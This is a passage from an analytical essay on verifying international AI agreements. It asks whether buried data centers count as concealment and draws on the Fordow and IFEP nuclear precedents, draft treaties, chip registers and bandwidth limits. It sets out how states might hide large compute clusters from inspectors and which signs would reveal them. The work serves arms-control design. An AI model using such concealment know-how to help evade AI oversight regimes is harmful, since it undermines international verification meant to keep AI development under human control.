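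A data center's heat is also more concentrated than a centrifuge plant's. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, roughly the same as a food-service building, according to a 2008 article in Physics Today, which concluded that infrared cameras could not find such a plant. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 10-megawatt data center uses about 5,000 watts per square meter. That is closer to the 10,000 watts of a gaseous diffusion plant, an older kind of enrichment plant that uses large compressors to pump uranium gas through barriers.

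Fordow was much easier to hide than a large data center would be, and it needed the mountain less for concealment. Its power use was modest enough that it could have sat in an ordinary industrial building without attracting attention from above. The heat from a cluster of 100,000 chips reveals its location, and burying the cluster does not reduce the heat it must release.

### What rock hides, and what it can't

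Rock keeps anyone looking from above from seeing how large the server halls are, how many racks of chips they hold or whether workers are adding more. On the surface, the mismatch between a small building and its large cooling towers helps analysts recognize a data center, but rock hides that too. The 10-megawatt threshold may therefore be too optimistic for an underground site.

Other signs remain, especially at a large site:

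- **Excavation:** At the density above, 100,000 chips would fill about 20,000 square meters. If the halls were six meters high, workers would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, or some 16,000 truckloads of 20 tonnes each.
- **Power supply:** A supply of 150 megawatts could serve about 120,000 American homes. It needs a large substation and high-voltage lines, or a power plant on the site.
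- **Heat:** The mountain cannot simply absorb it. Spread evenly through a million tonnes of rock, 150 megawatts would warm the rock by about 16°C a day, so the operator has to carry the heat out to air or water.
- **Deliveries:** A standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s, so the site would need 12,500 servers, along with transformers, pumps and network equipment.
- **Staff:** Large clusters break down often. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta in which 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions. If the rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Some of these need a technician to replace or reconnect a part.

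None of these signs proves that a site is a data center. Mines also produce heaps of rock and use heavy trucks and large fans. The digging at Fordow puzzled the CIA for years, and the tunnels at Kumchang-ri turned out to be empty. But 150 megawatts of steady heat from a mountain would be much harder to explain than digging alone, and the heat would last as long as the chips were running.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that ground sensors, unlike satellites, can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery inside an underground site. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one. People who work at a site can reveal it however deep it is. An exiled opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and a data center with hundreds of staff and suppliers would give investigators many possible sources.

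### Underground or underwater?

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed, and briefly compared this with hiding one underground. Seawater makes cooling easy, and ordinary submarine cables can supply enough power. But nobody can enter a sealed capsule to replace a broken part, so the operator would need many spare chips and connections. Building the capsules and laying the cables would also involve a few shipyards and specialized ships, which satellites can monitor.

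They concluded that a state trying to evade an agreement would probably prefer an underground site to an underwater one, because technicians could reach the equipment and the construction would attract less notice, although the finished site might be easier to detect. They thought a data center in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be even easier to set up unnoticed. They analyzed the underwater case in detail but gave the alternatives only a few sentences, so the ranking is an informed judgment. If the ranking is right, a rule aimed only at deep sites would miss the most likely location for a hidden data center.

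Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They also stress that there is little public research on the question. An inspectorate could therefore be fairly confident of noticing a very large buried cluster, especially during construction, but much less confident that no medium-sized one existed.

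Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI system, so an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller data centers. At 1,500 watts per chip, Fordow's 0.6 megawatts would power only about 400 H100s. If 400 chips were ever enough to cause serious harm, satellites would have little chance of finding a data center that small, whether it was under a mountain or on an ordinary street.

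## Should declaration rather than depth decide when buried compute counts as concealment?

If an AI agreement covers data centers too small for satellites to find, inspectors will learn of most of them only from what states report. The drafters then have to decide when a report is due, and whether it is enough if the chips are under a mountain. They could choose among three rules:

- **Burial rule:** An underground site counts as concealed, whatever the state has reported about it.
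- **Declaration rule:** A site counts as concealed only if the state failed to report it by the deadline.
- **Access rule:** A site, buried or not, counts as concealed unless the state reported it on time, gave its exact location and lets inspectors in.

### Five sites under the three rules

| Site | Burial rule | Declaration rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow in 2008 | Concealed | Concealed under the modified Code 3.1, not under the original | Concealed under the modified Code 3.1, not under the original |
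| Fordow in 2023 | Concealed | Not concealed | Not concealed, if inspections can make up for a late report |
| IFEP in November 2026 | Probably concealed | Not concealed, if Iran's letter was on time | Concealed |
| Bunker data center, declared and inspected | Concealed | Not concealed | Not concealed |
| Surface data center, undeclared | Not concealed | Concealed | Concealed |

The burial rule would wrongly treat a company that rents out server space in an old mine and welcomes inspectors as guilty of concealment, and it would miss a government that hid its chips in a warehouse. Teague and colleagues rated underground sites and disguised industrial buildings as more likely ways to cheat than the seabed, but the rule would not cover the disguised buildings. It would also catch offices with servers in the basement unless the drafters set a minimum depth, and any minimum would be arbitrary.

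Whether Iran was already required to report Fordow to the IAEA in 2008 depended on which version of Code 3.1 applied. The declaration and access rules therefore give a clear answer only if everyone agrees on the deadline beforehand.

By 2023 inspectors were measuring Fordow's uranium every month. Under a literal reading of the access rule, the plant would still count as concealed, because Iran had reported it later than the modified code required. It makes more sense to say that the concealment ended once inspectors had checked the plant, and that the late report remained a breach. Iran also changed the piping in January 2023 without reporting it, which shows that the duty to report has to cover changes inside a site.

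IFEP, the enrichment plant Iran declared in June 2025, is the only one of the five on which the declaration and access rules clearly disagree. Under the declaration rule, the plant doesn't count as concealed because Iran declared it by letter, even though the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is. The burial rule is hard to apply because, without the exact location, outsiders can only guess that the plant is in a tunnel.

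The access rule fits IFEP best, but it needs an exception for emergencies such as the bombing that led the IAEA to cancel its first visit. Iran became responsible for the lack of access later, when it would not show inspectors the design even at an office in Tehran, where they could have read it without entering a target.

Iran might object that "concealed" implies an intention to hide something. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could avoid this problem by defining a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that the other states could also presume the refusing state has broken the underlying rules. Inspectors would then only have to show that the state had kept them out.

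### What the draft agreements contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty that the United States and China would lead. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of Nvidia's later GB200 chips exceeds that limit.

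Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips.

The 120 days may be too short. States would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day under Scher and colleagues' timetable, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters would take up to two years. Under a strict declaration rule, a country that had overlooked 20 chips in a university laboratory would count as concealing them on day 121. An agreement would need to tolerate some small, honest omissions.

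Scher and colleagues do not forbid underground data centers. They want each site to be open to physical inspection, which might mean inspectors can reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They also want few enough sites for monitoring to be feasible. A bunker could meet both conditions. Fordow, a few hours by road from Tehran's international airport, would have met the first. They discuss buried power lines only as a way to hide a data center's electricity supply, and they expect satellites to notice the digging.

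One clause in the AI draft by Scher and colleagues might restrict burial indirectly. It bars states from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", where "national technical means" covers satellites and other remote sensing. The wording comes from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, in which the United States and the Soviet Union added that the ban did not require them to change their current construction practices. The AI draft has no such sentence.

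A rock roof blocks a satellite's view, but a government that wanted protection from drones could say it did not build the roof to conceal anything. The drafters could prevent this argument by adding that an underground site complies if the state has declared it and inspectors can enter.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using geophysical sensing to make it harder to build underground data centers in secret. Intelligence agencies already use this method to find tunnels, but Scher and Thiergart add that it may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only this one includes geophysical sensing. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors.

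Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Whatever its depth, Fordow would have failed that test because it was on a Revolutionary Guard base. By contrast, Scher and colleagues would let armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their own clusters under less intrusive checks, so an underground cluster on a military base might get fewer inspections than a commercial one in a mine.

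### What inspectors would check in a bunker

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. These tasks closely match the IAEA's two conclusions about declared and undeclared nuclear material. The second task includes looking for both hidden data centers and unreported activity in known ones.

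Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of a known data center to look for hidden rooms. This is harder underground. An inspector can measure the outside of an ordinary building and see whether the rooms inside add up, but a tunnel complex has no outside wall. Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart warn that this works poorly if the site mixes old and new chips, because their efficiency differs.

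For the declared chips, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that inspectors check each chip's identifier against the state's list and examine records of large training runs. It cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as the main precedent for inspecting hardware this closely.

Putting a data center inside a mountain would make it easier to monitor what leaves. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants for up to thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. This method would suit a bunker with two guarded entrances, because nobody could carry chips out any other way.

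Counting the chips doesn't show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart's most developed idea for addressing this problem is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups must constantly exchange updates to the whole model. When chips only answer users' questions, little more than text has to pass in and out of each group.

They worked through an example with Meta's Llama 3 model and groups of 128 chips:

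| Activity | Data each group must send or receive |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with methods that save bandwidth | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Answering users | 85 kilobytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |

The limit leaves enough capacity for answering users but makes even training designed to save bandwidth about 100 times slower. Inspectors could check the cables and switches in person and leave cameras behind. The numbers are illustrative, and better training methods could narrow the gap. But the method works as well underground as on the surface if inspectors can get in.

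### When should a state report a data center?

Iran declared Fordow two years late if the deadline was the decision to build, but about a year early if it was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could use the same deadlines, with chips in place of uranium, but the results would differ because companies can build data centers much faster than Iran built Fordow.

In October 2024 Nvidia announced that it and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had taken 122 days to build Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If the 122 days ended when training began, the first rack arrived around day 103. The table assumes that each company decided to build on the day work started.

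| Project | Decision to first chips | Warning if the report is due at the decision | Warning if it is due 180 days before chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 103 days | 103 days | 180 days |
| New bunker that takes three years | About 1,095 days | About 1,095 days | 180 days |
| Existing tunnel, fitted out as fast as Colossus | 103 days | 103 days | 180 days |

For the new bunker, as for Fordow, requiring a report when the decision to build is made gives much more warning than the 180-day deadline. For Colossus, the 180-day deadline is stricter. It would have fallen 77 days before work began, when, by assumption, xAI had not yet decided to build. xAI would therefore have had to report the project on the first day and keep the chips out for an extra 11 weeks. A company in a close race would resent that delay, but without it inspectors would have had little more than three months to prepare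 for one of the world's largest clusters.

An agreement could require a report at whichever deadline comes first. Inspectors would then have at least 180 days' warning of any project, and years of warning of a bunker that takes years to dig.

A tunnel dug for another purpose is harder to deal with. Suppose an army digs one in 2027 to store ammunition and hands it to an AI company in 2030. If the tunnel really was meant for ammunition, the state has nothing to report before 2030. But a state that planned a data center all along can give the same account, and, as in the dispute over Fordow, outsiders can't tell when it made the decision.

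Buildings above ground can pose the same problem. xAI put Colossus in a disused appliance factory that had stood for years, so the building's shell revealed nothing about the plan.

The drafters could reduce the problem by tying the deadline to events that leave records with other companies, such as an order for large transformers or a request for a grid connection. These records would help show what a site is for, since an ammunition store doesn't need 150 megawatts. A state could still forge its own papers, but it would also need its suppliers, some of them foreign, to keep quiet.

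The draft by Scher and colleagues has no early deadline of this kind for new sites. A state could leave an empty tunnel unreported until it wanted to move chips in, which requires 14 days' notice. The move also needs approval, which makes up for much of this, since the technical body could refuse until it had inspected the tunnel. The IAEA had no such power to keep uranium out of Fordow.

The power to refuse is useful only for chips that the technical body already tracks. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden data centers only once, when the agreement begins. Secret bunkers are therefore most dangerous if a state fills them with chips before then. Scher and colleagues advise governments not to build covert data centers now, partly because they would make a later agreement harder to reach.

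### How chips differ from uranium

Nuclear inspectors can often find traces of material after someone has removed it. At Turquzabad they found uranium particles in an open yard that Iran had already cleared. Chips, however, leave no residue to sample. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find, because from a distance they look like other computers and have no notable physical attributes. An inspector who arrives after the chips are gone might find heavy cabling and cooling pipes, but these would not show how many chips had been there or what they had computed.

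Chips are also easy to move and sell. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and needs no special container. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their draft counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, to stop owners from writing off chips that still work.

Delays in access therefore do more harm than at an enrichment plant. The draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving it. At an underground site, they would need to know about every exit.

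In other ways, chips are easier to track than uranium. Uranium gas is a bulk material, and some of it sticks to pipes or goes to waste, so inspectors have to allow for measurement errors. They can count chips individually, and each chip can carry a unique identifier. Some chips also contain a secret digital key that can prove their identity remotely, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would protect the key against a determined government. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can start counting there.

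The most important difference between an enrichment plant and a data center is what they produce. Enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh and seal, while a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy any number of times. Llama 3's largest version takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Fordow contained no uranium when Iran declared it, so inspectors could follow all the material from the start. But if a state reports a data center after it has run for six months, a model trained there may already be somewhere else.

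Separate data centers can also work together on one training run, so Scher and colleagues count chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work on the same task or have a fast enough connection. Ten chips in a tunnel and ten in an office could together exceed the limit. The duty to report should therefore apply to the chips wherever they are, just as the IAEA's rules apply to nuclear material as well as to the plants that handle it. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

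### Would depth make the rules harder to enforce?

Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in a few places, partly so that others can disable them if necessary. Their draft allows military strikes as a last resort. A bunker would weaken that threat even if it were declared, because it would help protect the chips from attack. Barak feared a similar "zone of immunity" at Fordow.

How much this matters depends on how long a forbidden training run takes. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals limit total training computation, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how quickly a cluster could reach each limit, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that its chips run at half their top speed.

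| Training limit | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations (one other proposal) | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations (two other proposals) | 3.2 years | 117 days |

The American bombers that attacked Fordow flew for 18 hours to reach it. Under the lowest limit, a cluster of 100,000 chips could exceed it well before bombers could make such a flight, whether the chips were in a bunker or a field. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips continuously, as the draft requires. Under the highest limit, rivals would have nearly four months to respond, and whether they could use force might depend on the thickness of the rock.

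The objection therefore holds for long training runs. But calling a declared bunker "concealed" would not make it easier to bomb, and it would give the owner one less reason to declare it. If governments want data centers to stay vulnerable, they can agree on that openly, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and argue about how much protection each may have.

They could also find ways to stop the chips without bombs. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. An expired license would stop chips at any depth. But governments could probably defeat such controls on today's chips, and Scher and colleagues think secure ones are two to five years away. Until then, a state that accepts a rival's deep bunkers gives up some of its ability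 to respond to cheating.

### Would a late declaration earn too much credit?

A state could keep a data center secret until it suspected that others had found it, then report it and claim credit for openness, as Iran may have done with Fordow. If a late report canceled the violation, the state would face no penalty for having kept the site secret.

The remedy is to judge the site and the state separately. The site stops being concealed once inspectors have checked it, but the state still has to answer for the months when it hid the site. A late report should prompt a search for other hidden sites. The agreement could also require the chips to stay off until inspectors had counted them and examined the records. The draft already provides for switching off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

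The penalty for reporting late can't be too harsh, or a state with a secret data center would never come forward. The first 120 days in Scher and colleagues' proposal work as a kind of amnesty, and the proposal suggests that governments pay owners to bring in their chips. A late report deserves less credit for a data center than for an enrichment plant that has not started operating, because no penalty can recover a model the state has already trained and copied.

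### What if a state declares a site and then closes it?

IFEP went uninspected for seventeen months after Iran declared it. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could have performed about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 4,000 times Scher and colleagues' limit. The amount of computation possible during such a gap is the main reason to prefer the access rule to the declaration rule.

Scher and colleagues require continuous monitoring at declared sites, but their procedure for suspicious sites has a serious gap. A challenge inspection, which another state can request at short notice, needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own bunkers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, a challenge inspection goes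 ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council votes to stop it.

A declaration is still worth having if the state later expels the inspectors. Other states would know at once that something had changed, and would know where the site was and how many chips it had held. The IAEA has such a record for Fordow but not for IFEP. An agreement should therefore forbid a state from switching on chips at a new site until inspectors have made a first full visit.

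### Would the register help an attacker?

The 2025 strikes provide little evidence that declaring a site makes an attack more likely. But the draft AI treaty would give potential attackers much more information than the IAEA gives its Board. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, including the exact location of a smaller country's chips, to the United States and China, the two governments best able to destroy those chips. The treaty would also let member states attack AI hardware in some circumstances and would ask the others not to retaliate.

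Registering a very large data center reveals little, since satellites can find it anyway. For a cluster of a few hundred chips in an unmarked building, the secrecy of its address may be its main protection. The technical body could keep such addresses sealed until it needed to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose approximate location could be verified by measuring how long their signals take to reach known servers. That might confirm which country the chips are in without revealing the building, but it would not be enough for an inspection.

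The draft allows an attack only if a state has credible evidence that the target is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty, and the executive council reviews each attack afterwards. The United States and China would again control that review. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, but the draft contains no equivalent promise. One could cover every data center that a state has declared and keeps open to inspectors, and lapse if the state stops admitting them. A government that feared an air attack would then have a reason to declare its underground data center and keep it open to inspectors.
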